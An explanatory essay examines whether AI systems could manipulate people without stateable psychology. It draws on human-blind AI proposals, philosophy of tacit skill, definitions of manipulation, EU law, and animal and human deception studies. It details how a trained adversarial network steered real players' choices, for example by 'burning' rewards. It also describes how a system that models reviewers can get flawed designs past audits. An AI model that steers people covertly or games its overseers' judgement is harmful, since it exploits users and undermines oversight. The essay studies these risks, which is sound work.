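# Can an AI manipulate people without being able to state any psychology?

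## What would it mean for an AI to be blind to people?

A human-blind AI is a system that developers have built or trained to have no usable model of human beings. It might design aircraft engines or prove theorems better than any person could, yet have no basis for judging what people want, fear or overlook. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and it is a proposal for making some future, more powerful system safer. A system with no knowledge of people should have difficulty manipulating them. No leading product works this way. The large language models behind today's chatbots are trained on enormous quantities of human writing, so they are far from human-blind.

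The proposal assumes that an AI must be able to state some psychology in order to manipulate people. People who are good at getting their way often cannot explain how they do it. If a machine could learn a similar skill from records of what people do, or from rewards that depend on how they respond, it might exploit human weaknesses without being able to state any psychology, and an examiner would not discover this by asking it about people.

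Steering, a neutral term, means moving people's choices or beliefs toward some target, as a road sign does. Manipulation is steering that works by exploiting a weakness or bypassing a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether it also requires intent.

### Why some researchers want to leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an early version of the idea, which he called a "behaviorist genie". "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines it as an AI that avoids modelling minds in more detail than a whitelist of approved models allows. It would understand material objects and technology extremely well but minds poorly, including its own. The idea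 is attractive because such an AI could still achieve something large, and few other restrictions look likely to make an AI safer to build without also making it useless.

Besides keeping the AI from manipulating its programmers, the aims include avoiding "mindcrime", the mistreatment of a person simulated in such detail that the simulation itself could suffer. The entry sketches two broad designs. In one, the AI detects when a modelling problem is becoming a mind-modelling problem and falls back on the approved models. That requires reliably detecting every attempt to model a human, including when the AI is modelling something that humans have merely affected. The AI might be allowed a somewhat richer model of its programmers, so that it could follow their intentions, but not one good enough for psychological manipulation. In the other design, the AI runs a known algorithm, does not improve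 itself, and takes up a new subject only when human monitors approve it. This would be hard to manage if the system tried to open a new human-modelling domain every second and the monitors had to check each one.

Both designs need someone or something to recognise models of humans. A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that developers would accept such a loss of usefulness. The commenter also thought that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way.

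*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant of DeepMind and MIRI, makes the fullest case for human-blind systems. They use "human models" to mean anything a system learns from people's stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, as well as attempts to imitate human thinking. Their main argument is about audits, and their example is a city that wants a mass transit system.

Suppose developers have an AI that can produce designs for a city. They are fairly confident that it is safe, but not certain, so they test it in a sandbox on data from a made-up city, then from stranger made-up cities. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The developers must now decide whether to run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes. Kumar and Garrabrant think this depends largely on how the AI arrived at designs that people approve of. If it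 has no model of people, it could not have aimed at approval, so the fact that a design looks good is decent evidence that it is good. If it does model people, the design may fit the city's needs in some respects and the reviewers' tastes in others. The reviewers would struggle to notice where their tastes differ from the city's needs, because they are using the same judgement that the system has learned to satisfy.

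The underlying claim is that a design that looks good is less likely to be good as the system's knowledge shifts from what is good to what looks good. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 90% of the time. Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers tend to miss, so that they approve 80% of its bad designs. An approved design is then good only about 53% of the time, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

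Kumar and Garrabrant also describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, so the audit becomes less independent. They compare it to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, and whose marks go up but become a worse guide to what the student knows. They concede that some of the pressure remains in a system without human models, since developers who reject bad-looking results and rework the system will tend to end up with whatever gets past them. But they expect this outer-loop selection to be weaker.

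The same reasoning covers behaviour that nobody planned to audit, such as breaking into secure systems, concealing activity or manipulating the operators. A good psychological model makes all of these easier, because a system can use it to infer what mistakes people will make. *Thoughts on Human Models* therefore claims that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." If a bug makes the finished system slightly different from the intended one, it is better for designs close to the intended one to be harmless.

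*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation that focused mainly, on Garrabrant's side, on what an overseer could tell by looking inside a system. Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them in order to manipulate them. Rohin Shah of DeepMind agreed that the second distinction was harder to make, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He also named the main drawback of keeping a system blind to people. People who supervise how a system reasons, and not only its results, give it feedback full of information about themselves, so a developer who insists on blindness gives up much of that supervision. Shah preferred to push AI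 toward tasks like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their arguments as decisive either. They admitted that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to people, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. They advised developers to decide early whether to model humans, because they thought it was worth doing only if done very well. This advice assumes developers can tell whether they have modelled humans very well or not at all, and the older philosophical literature on skill is relevant to that assumption.

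### Knowing that and knowing how

Knowing how to swim seems to be a different sort of knowledge from knowing that Turin is in Italy. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this distinction famous by attacking the view that intelligent action always consists in applying facts the agent has first considered. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagines a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil memorises and can recite them all, but he may still play stupidly. He may fail to see which maxim fits the position, or see it and not know how to apply it. Giving him a further maxim about how to apply maxims doesn't solve the problem, because he would need to know how to apply that one too.

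People can also have a skill without being able to state its rules, and this matters more for a human-blind AI. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) describes a wit who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but can't give a recipe when asked for one. More relevantly, he opens the book by observing that teachers, magistrates, parents, lovers and enemies all deliberately influence other minds, by means such as persuasion, bribery and mockery, and adjust their methods according to the results. Many of them, he notes, could not state the rules that govern the concepts they use. In the earlier lecture, Ryle had listed persuading juries, along with cooking omelettes, among the things a person may know how to do.

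Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can ride well with no idea, or a mistaken one, of how she keeps her balance. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) extends the point from bodily skills to reading other people. We recognise the mood in a face without being able to say, except vaguely, which signs we went by. He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they answered incorrectly.

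Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* surveys the debate. Intellectualists hold that it is. On their view, a swimmer knows that a certain way of moving is a way to swim, and knows this in a practical form that a spectator lacks. Their opponents point to cases like the patient H.M., who could not form new memories of facts after brain surgery. Over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he stored no new facts about the task. The case is not clear-cut, because he needed a spoken reminder of what the task was before each trial. The dispute matters little for someone examining an AI, though. Several intellectualists accept that a person may know a fact in the practical way and be unable to put it into words, so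 both sides allow for a skill that its owner cannot explain.

Ryle would have objected to applying all this carelessly to machines. He observed that a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet we call the trainer intelligent, not the seal. Skill in his sense includes detecting and correcting one's own lapses. But a system can be harmful without being intelligent by that standard, so his objection affects what we should call the skill more than whether we should worry about it. Ryle also thought it was always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, even when that person cannot. If the same is true of machines, an outside investigator might be able to describe what a system has learned about people even when the system cannot.

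### Learning from reward, and reading minds

A machine can acquire unexplained skill through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it toward those that earn more reward, which is a number. For example, a shop's website might word an offer in two ways, either plainly or with "ends tonight" added. For each wording, the program stores an estimate of how often it leads to a sale. After each visitor, it moves the estimate for the wording it used a tenth of the way toward the outcome, counting a sale as 1 and no sale as 0. An estimate of 0.20 rises to 0.28 after a sale and drops to 0.18 after a failure. The program mostly shows the wording with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. If deadlines make shoppers hurry, it will soon show them deadlines nearly all the time, whether or not the offer really ends tonight, even though all it has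 stored about people is two numbers. Larger systems replace the two numbers with a neural network that has millions or billions of adjustable values, so the choice can depend on who is looking and what happened earlier. The reward still contains no explanation of why an action worked. Humans can learn in a similar way. Polanyi mentions experiments in which a person learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel.

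Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Researchers also use the term for the body of theory that some of them think underlies this ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* divides the ability into predicting what people do, attributing mental states to them, and explaining what they do by those states. Psychologists often test for it with a false-belief task. In the example given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Theory of Mind*, a girl called Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, someone moves the toy to a cupboard, and children are asked where Jill will look when she comes back. Younger children consistently choose the cupboard, where the toy really is, while older ones choose the drawer, because they can keep track of a belief that they know to be false.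 The shop's program could not even attempt this task, because it predicts what shoppers do in one narrow setting without attributing any belief or desire to them.

### What a system can state and what it can do

Declarative psychology is knowledge about people that a system can state or use to answer questions, for example that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Procedural competence is the ability to do something reliably, whether or not the system can say how. A tacit model of humans is information about how people respond that shapes a system's actions but that the system cannot state. The shop's two estimates are close to the smallest tacit model one could build. Ryle would have disliked the term, because he thought talk of "implicit" knowledge brought facts back into an account of skill. The term is closer to Polanyi's view, and it suits machines well enough, since a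 trained system does store something from its training on people.

Being able to state psychology and being able to steer people can come apart, which gives four combinations.

| | Can steer people | Cannot steer people |
|---|---|---|
| **Can state the psychology** | A trial lawyer who wins over juries and teaches a course on how she does it | A student who has memorised a textbook on persuasion and never talks anyone into anything |
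| **Cannot state the psychology** | A dog that has learned which look gets it food from the table | A program that checks mathematical proofs |

Advocates of human-blind AI want a far more capable version of the proof checker, but they risk getting a far more capable version of the dog, which manipulates people without being able to state any psychology. The shop's program already does this too, so the dispute is about how much manipulation is possible this way. A sceptic can say that a begging look and a false deadline are single tricks, found by trial and error in a setting that never changes. On this view, manipulating a wary person toward an unfamiliar goal takes beliefs about what that person thinks and wants, and a system ought to be able to report those beliefs. The opposing view is that with enough feedback a system learns more tricks and begins to fit them to the person and the moment,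 until they achieve much of what such beliefs would.

A verbal test, in which an examiner asks a system questions to find out what it knows about people, cannot decide between these views because it distinguishes the table's rows but not its columns. Neither the dog nor the proof checker could answer any of the questions. To tell them apart, the examiner needs a steering test, which checks whether a system can change the choices or beliefs of real or simulated people.

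## Does manipulating someone require understanding them?

The definition of "manipulation" might quickly settle the dispute over human-blind AI. If the word applies only when the manipulator intends to lead someone astray, or has some idea of what that person thinks, then a system with only a tacit model of humans could harm people but not manipulate them, just as a falling branch can kill someone but not murder them.

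Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing someone's reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every use of the word.

To compare the proposals, suppose a video app orders its feed to keep people watching. From data on which clips each account watched, when and for how long, its software learns that a few thousand accounts stay on much longer if betting clips come up after midnight. Most of these users gamble, and some have been trying to stop. They swipe the same clips away at noon. Nobody at the company has noticed the pattern, and the software contains no concept of gambling, tiredness or temptation, only numbers that give betting clips a higher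 score for these accounts at one in the morning.

### Influence the victim cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) hold in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They add in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

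The feed easily meets the definition. A gambler sees the clips, but he doesn't see that they arrive at the hour when he is least able to resist them, and he has no practical way to find out. The definition depends mainly on what he notices and where he is weak. The feed picks out the right people at the right hour, and that seems to be enough to count as "targeting" a weakness, though someone could insist that targeting a weakness requires knowing that it is one.

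The definition is too narrow because much manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or its purpose, and most guilt trips are just as open. If the app labelled each clip "because you watch betting videos at night", its influence would no longer be hidden, but the gambler might find the clips just as hard to resist.

Some philosophers respond that the manipulator's intentions must stay hidden. Gregory Whitfield, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as an intentional attempt to get someone to want or do something other than what the manipulator thinks that person wants, by methods that leave the intention deniable. This rules out a tacit model in advance, because the feed has no intentions to deny and no beliefs about what anyone wants.

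AI researchers have mostly kept the simpler idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. This definition doesn't require a theory of machine minds, because a trained system can have an objective in the modest sense that its training increased some quantity. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

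### Indifference to a person's reasons

The open cases led Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, to define manipulation differently in *(Online) Manipulation*, as careless influence. On his view, a manipulator chooses a method without caring whether it reveals reasons for the other person to think, feel or act as the manipulator wishes. An honest adviser chooses an argument partly because it will help you judge a plan, while a manipulator might use the same argument but would have used flattery if that had worked better. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that he later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators scheme with great care.

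The feed fits this closely. It puts a betting clip first because it predicts more watching, and the ranking doesn't depend on whether the clip gives the gambler any reason to stay up. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, Klenk discusses recommender systems and generative AI as part of a discussion of influence that is neither intended nor accidental. A system with no usable model of people could hardly avoid this kind of indifference, since it cannot represent their reasons.

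The definition may be too broad, however. The same ranking rule shows a lesson on chord changes to someone learning the guitar, with no more regard for her reasons, and it would be strange to say that the feed had manipulated her. Klenk's view does at least allow that a human-blind system can influence people without manipulating them. A theorem prover, for example, changes what mathematicians believe without representing their reasons, but its developers select its outputs for validity, and a valid proof is a good reason to believe a theorem.

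### Intent

Other definitions require the influencer to intend something. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's the most significant of these. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, for example by making a belief false or drawing too much attention to something of little relevance. Claudia Mills's definition is more demanding, because the manipulator must knowingly pass off bad reasons as good ones. The feed doesn't attempt anything or know anything about reasons, so it can't manipulate the gambler under either definition.

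But the same ideas fit the feed well if we drop the requirement of intention. Under Anne Barnhill's definition, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an influence is manipulative if it makes someone fall short of those ideals in a way that is typically not in their interest. In Noggle's newer "mistake account", manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake, such as acting against one's own better judgement. Someone who has resolved to stop gambling but places a bet at one in the morning makes that mistake.

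Even in people, manipulation doesn't seem to require much intention. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means, and may not be aware of the aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who give her too little attention. Joan is plausibly manipulating them into feeling guilty, even though she has never consciously meant to. Small children also behave manipulatively before they can form the complicated intentions that some definitions require. But Joan presumably wants her relatives' attention, and the child wants a biscuit. Software may want nothing, so an argument for relaxing the requirement for people doesn't automatically apply to software.

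In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle considers an algorithm much like the feed, which tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps whatever increases purchases or engagement. One could say that manipulation requires no state of mind, or that it does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate, but Noggle expects many readers to find both answers unappealing. Other philosophers say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or exerts "manipulation-like" influence. One could also call the algorithm manipulative because its designers took too little care to prevent what it did. This last option fits the betting case, because the company never checked.

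*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses on systems that manipulate without any human wanting them to.

They define "incentive" precisely with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from a system's decisions to what those decisions affect, and on to its reward. A system has an incentive to control something about a user if it can raise its reward by changing that thing. In the betting case, one path runs from the choice of clip, through how tempted the gambler feels, to how long he watches. The path exists whether or not anything in the software represents temptation, because it is a fact about the software's situation. Carroll and colleagues add that the incentive depends on the system's power. A system will often have reason to influence people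 if it can do so easily, but not if its outputs barely affect them.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* quotes a definition of intent that doesn't require human-like thought. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how that behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. The feed is a borderline case because it plans only over a very short period, comparing clips each night by predicted watching time and showing the best one. A feed that gave up some watching time this week to build a betting habit that produced a gain next month would have much more intent. The other two dimensions are covertness and harm. The feed's influence is covert, and the gambler who is trying to stop loses money, although someone who enjoys a small bet may come to no harm.

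A definition of manipulation therefore excludes a tacit model only if it requires the manipulator to have beliefs about the victim or a purpose of its own. Under such a definition, we would no longer call the feed manipulative, but the gambler would lose just as much. Barnhill argues that, for many purposes in applied ethics, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that provoked the complaint. Here, the complaint is that software finds the hour when someone is weakest and uses it.

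### What European law requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the word "effect" to a change in drafting, since the original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour.

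The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret "purposefully" broadly, although the word seems to require intention. They apply it to techniques that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or that "objectively aim" to undermine it, and they include systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because they earn it better ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements supply the reward. It might also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance at its task.

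Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, confirms that the company need not have intended significant harm. But it allows that there may be no intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. The Commission also excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the company took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

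The company would have difficulty using that exception for its betting feed. The feed repeats the pattern every night because its training rewarded it, and the company took no precautions. Whether the feed broke the law would probably depend more on how much harm it did. Financial loss can count as harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers the overall threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective. A separate prohibition on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so a gambling habit might fall outside it.

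A company that breaks either prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the prohibitions. Under the Commission's interpretation, though, a company could not defend itself by showing that its system could not describe the weakness it exploited.

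### People who persuade and manipulate

Definitions and laws can allow for manipulation without understanding, but they can't show how often or to what extent it happens. Human persuaders are a natural source of evidence.

Political campaigns pay professionals to know which messages will change minds. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 campaign messages in survey experiments with 67,215 participants, and asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public expected messages to have larger effects than they did, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's.

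This doesn't demonstrate skill without theory. The practitioners may have had little of either, and predicting the average effect of a written message gives nobody a chance to watch a listener and adjust. But it does suggest that a campaign shouldn't rely on what its experts believe about persuasion. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a hundred advertising experiments that campaigns had commissioned. Some advertisements persuaded people more than others, by small but useful amounts, and an advertisement's features didn't reliably predict which would persuade most. A campaign could still become more persuasive by testing several advertisements and running the best one, without anyone learning why it worked better.

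Psychologists have also asked whether manipulative people are unusually good at inferring what others think and want. They usually measure manipulativeness with the Mach-IV, a questionnaire named after Machiavelli, in which people rate how much they agree with cynical statements about handling others. Paal and Bereczkei (2007), in *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism*, gave adults this questionnaire and a theory-of-mind test, in which they answered questions about what characters in stories thought and wanted. They found no significant relation between the two scores.

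Later results support the same conclusion or a stronger one. *Mind-reading and manipulation* (Lyons, Caldwell and Shultz, 2010) found that more manipulative people did worse on theory-of-mind tests. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis, found that people higher in Machiavellianism tended to have lower emotional intelligence, which includes recognising what others feel.

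Someone can hold cynical opinions and still be bad at manipulation, so these results may not apply to people who do it well. There is also some contrary evidence. In *Machiavellianism and spontaneous mentalization*, Esperger and Bereczkei (2012) reported that manipulative people were more inclined to think about others' mental states without being asked. They may be no better than other people at working out what someone is thinking, but try to do it more often.

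In *Machiavellian people's success results from monitoring their partners*, Czibor and Bereczkei (2012) had players in a group decide how much money to contribute to a common pot. Players who scored high on a Machiavellianism questionnaire ended up with more money, and their choices depended more on what the other players had done. A machine could learn from feedback to watch what people do and adjust to it, but the players may also have used other skills.

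### What people can report about influence

Even if a skilled manipulator can explain how he does it, his explanation may be wrong. *Telling more than we can know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects evidence that people are often poor at identifying what influenced their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

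In another study, students memorised pairs of words and later answered what seemed to be unrelated questions. Those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across several pairs, the memorised words raised the rate of the expected answers from about 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers, they hardly ever mentioned the words. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or their mothers used it.

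Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this position draw on common theories about why anyone would do such a thing, and that outsiders who hear a description of the situation give much the same reasons. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal reports as data*, defended a narrower kind of self-report, arguing that people can accurately report thoughts that occupy their attention while they work on a task. Their argument doesn't cover the many influences that people never attend to.

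The stocking study also shows that people can miss an influence that no one has tried to conceal. A shopkeeper who saw that the goods on the right sold better could put the most expensive ones there without knowing why this worked, and few customers would notice.

A defender of verbal tests can still object that human manipulators are a poor comparison. A con man may never have read a psychology book, but he can tell you that he mentioned another buyer because the victim was afraid of missing out. Nearly all adults understand people in terms of beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology, and can state some of it if asked. A machine that could state that much would not pass as human-blind.

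The objection is right that all adults who manipulate people have some psychology, which limits what evidence from them can establish. But their folk psychology may not be what produces the skill. The shoppers gave sensible explanations that left out what had influenced them, and a con man's explanation of his own methods could be incomplete in the same way. He may have learned them by repeating whatever worked and come up with the theory afterwards.

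Young children are a better comparison. Newton, Reddy and Bull (2000), in *Children's everyday deception and performance on false-belief tasks*, asked mothers about their children's deceptions at home. Children who failed false-belief tasks deceived in much the same variety of ways as children who passed. The children who failed still understood some things about people, since a three-year-old can tell you that her father is cross.

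### Animals that deceive

Animals cannot state any psychology, so the objection does not apply to them. In South Africa, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten watched a young baboon they called Paul approach an adult female who had just dug up a corm, an edible underground stem. Paul screamed. His mother ran in and chased the other female away, and Paul ate the corm.

Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, gathered similar reports from other primatologists, and by 1990 they had 253. They defined tactical deception as using normal behaviour in a way that another animal is likely to misinterpret, to the deceiver's advantage. This definition is based on what the behaviour achieves and leaves open whether the deceiver knows anything about the other's mind.

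Paul may have understood that his mother would think the female had attacked him. Or he may have screamed once before because an adult really threatened him, found himself alone with the food, and tried screaming again. Whiten and Byrne accepted that simple learning could explain many of the reports, but thought that some, mainly from great apes, suggested that the animals understood what others intend or believe.

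Penn and Povinelli (2007) argued in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling a 'theory of mind'* that even controlled experiments had not shown that animals reason about other minds. In a well-known experiment by Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one for food preferred food that a barrier hid from the dominant. The low-ranking chimpanzee might have reasoned about what its rival could see, or it might have followed a rule about behaviour, such as avoiding food that a dominant animal has faced. An animal has to work out what another sees from something observable, such as which way it is facing. A rule that links this observation directly to the other animal's likely behaviour makes the same prediction without any concept of seeing, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

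Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, came closer to separating an understanding of what someone believes from a rule about their visible behaviour. Apes first got to know a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. One group learned that it was opaque, and the other learned that they could see through it close up. Both groups then watched the same film, in which an object moved while a person was behind a barrier of that kind. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look toward the place where the person would mistakenly expect the object to be, and the others did not. A rule about the person's visible behaviour has trouble explaining this difference, since both groups saw the same behaviour.

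If Penn and Povinelli are right, learned rules can produce deception as varied as that in Whiten and Byrne's collection. If they are wrong, and apes do keep track of what others see and believe, then an animal can use that information without being able to report it. Either way, a verbal test is a poor measure of the ability to manipulate. The second possibility also weakens the sceptic's argument that a system that steers people by modelling their beliefs should be able to state those beliefs.

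The domestic cat is the clearest case of an animal exploiting people specifically. In *The cry embedded within the purr*, McComb, Taylor and colleagues (2009) recorded cats purring when they were trying to get food and when they were not. They played the recordings at equal volume to 50 people, who judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. Even people who had never owned a cat heard the difference. The food-seeking purrs contained an extra high-pitched component, averaging around 380 hertz, which is within the range of a human baby's cry. When the researchers removed only that component, listeners found the purrs less urgent.

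McComb suggested that cats learn to exaggerate the cry when it works. If so, cats take advantage of people's sensitivity to crying babies without needing to know anything about babies or parents. The researchers measured how the purrs sounded to listeners, not how quickly owners fed their cats, so they didn't establish how much the sound changes what people do. The recordings also provide no evidence that a cat could use the cry to get anything other than food.

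## Can a network trained only on records of choices steer people?

A cat uses one sound to get food from people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a machine could learn a wider range of ways to influence people from data, and measured what people chose in response. They trained small neural networks on records of people playing three simple computer games, then let the networks run the games for new players. The networks were given no psychology and could not produce sentences.

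### One network to predict people and another to steer them

Dezfouli and colleagues built an artificial player for their system to practise on. They ruled out the obvious approach, reinforcement learning with people, because the training takes a huge number of games and people are slow to respond.

The artificial player is a recurrent neural network, which carries a few numbers forward from one step to the next so that earlier events can affect its current output. On each trial, it takes in the person's last choice, the reward that followed and what is now on the screen. It then updates those numbers and gives a probability for each choice the person could make next. The penalty on each trial is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the choice the person actually made. The penalty is 0.22 if *p* is 0.8, and 1.61 if *p* is 0.2. Training adjusts the network to minimize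 the total penalty.

The records came from ordinary versions of the games, in which nobody was trying to steer the players. *Models that learn how humans learn*, an earlier paper on this kind of predictor, emphasises that the method makes minimal assumptions about how people learn. The method also predicted choices more accurately than the hand-built models it was compared with. The predictors in the steering experiments were tiny: the best ones for the three games carried forward ten, eight and three numbers respectively, according to Dezfouli and colleagues' supplement.

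Next, the researchers froze the predictor and trained a second network, the "adversary", to steer it. The adversary controlled what the predictor experienced, such as which choices would earn a reward, and earned its own reward whenever the predictor did what the researchers wanted. In two of the three games, it also received the predictor's internal numbers. Because rewarding the predictor can affect its choices many trials later, the researchers trained the adversary to maximize its own total reward over a whole game.

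The researchers chose the final version solely by its results. For the first game, they compared 18 training set-ups at nine stages of training, and ran each of these 162 versions against the predictor 2,000 times. Selection alone took 324,000 simulated games, which shows why they did not practise on people.

Finally, they used the steering network to run games with real players. The predictor no longer made choices. It updated its internal numbers based on each player's choices, and the steering network used those numbers to set up the next trial.

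### How to make equal rewards look unequal

In the first game, a player chooses between two buttons 100 times, one on the left of the screen and one on the right, and sees a smiley face for a reward or a sad face for none. Before each choice, the steering network sets whether the left button, the right button, both or neither will give a reward. Its task is to get the player to favour one button, the target. The network must assign exactly 25 rewards to each button over the game, so it cannot reward only the target.

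Dezfouli and colleagues trained the predictor on 484 earlier players and tested the steering network on 157 new ones, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs. The new players chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from two buttons with equal rewards.

The network did this by using up the rewards it had to assign to the other button at times when the player was likely to press the target. This could work because players never see a reward on the button they did not press. The researchers call this "burning" rewards. The table gives an invented example in which the target is the left button.

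| Trial | Predicted chance of left | Left would pay | Right would pay | Player presses | Player sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | No | Left | Smiley |
| 2 | 70% | Yes | No | Left | Smiley |
| 3 | 85% | No | Yes | Left | Sad face |
| 4 | 80% | No | Yes | Left | Sad face |
| 5 | 60% | Yes | No | Right | Sad face |
| 6 | 75% | Yes | Yes | Left | Smiley |

Over these six trials, the network assigned almost as many rewards to the right button (three) as to the left (four). But the player won three of the five times she pressed the left and lost the only time she pressed the right. She had good reason to prefer the left, and no way of knowing that the right would have won on three of the trials when she pressed the left.

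Dezfouli and colleagues watched the network play against the predictor to find out how it did this. In one simulated game, the network began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the predictor had settled on the target, the network started using up the other button's rewards while the predictor wasn't choosing it. It also rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later and hardly affected the predictor's choices. When the predictor switched to the other button, the network briefly rewarded the target more often to bring it back.

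In another game, the predictor usually went back to the target button after trying the unwanted one and winning nothing. The network therefore assigned a reward to the unwanted button on the trial right after each failed try, when the predictor was likely to choose the target.

### Catching lapses and building trust

The second game tests whether people can stop themselves from acting out of habit. A player watches 350 shapes appear one at a time. Nine in ten are "go" shapes, such as an orange circle, and the player should press the space bar for each one. The rest are "no-go" shapes, such as a blue triangle, and the player should do nothing. Here the steering network could change only the order of the shapes, and its objective was to cause as many mistakes as possible. It received only the trial number and how many shapes of each kind it had used, with no information about the particular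 player.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the predictor on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. The 139 people who saw them in the network's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order. In the earlier records, people made more mistakes on no-go shapes late in the game. The network put more of these shapes toward the end but kept them spread out, since a cluster would probably have made players more careful again.

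An increase of about two errors in 350 trials is modest, though the researchers consider it an achievement in such a simple task. It shows that the network had learned when people slip, because pressing the bar at a blue triangle is simply a mistake. The two-button game cannot show this, since a player who favours the generous-looking button may be reasoning sensibly from misleading evidence.

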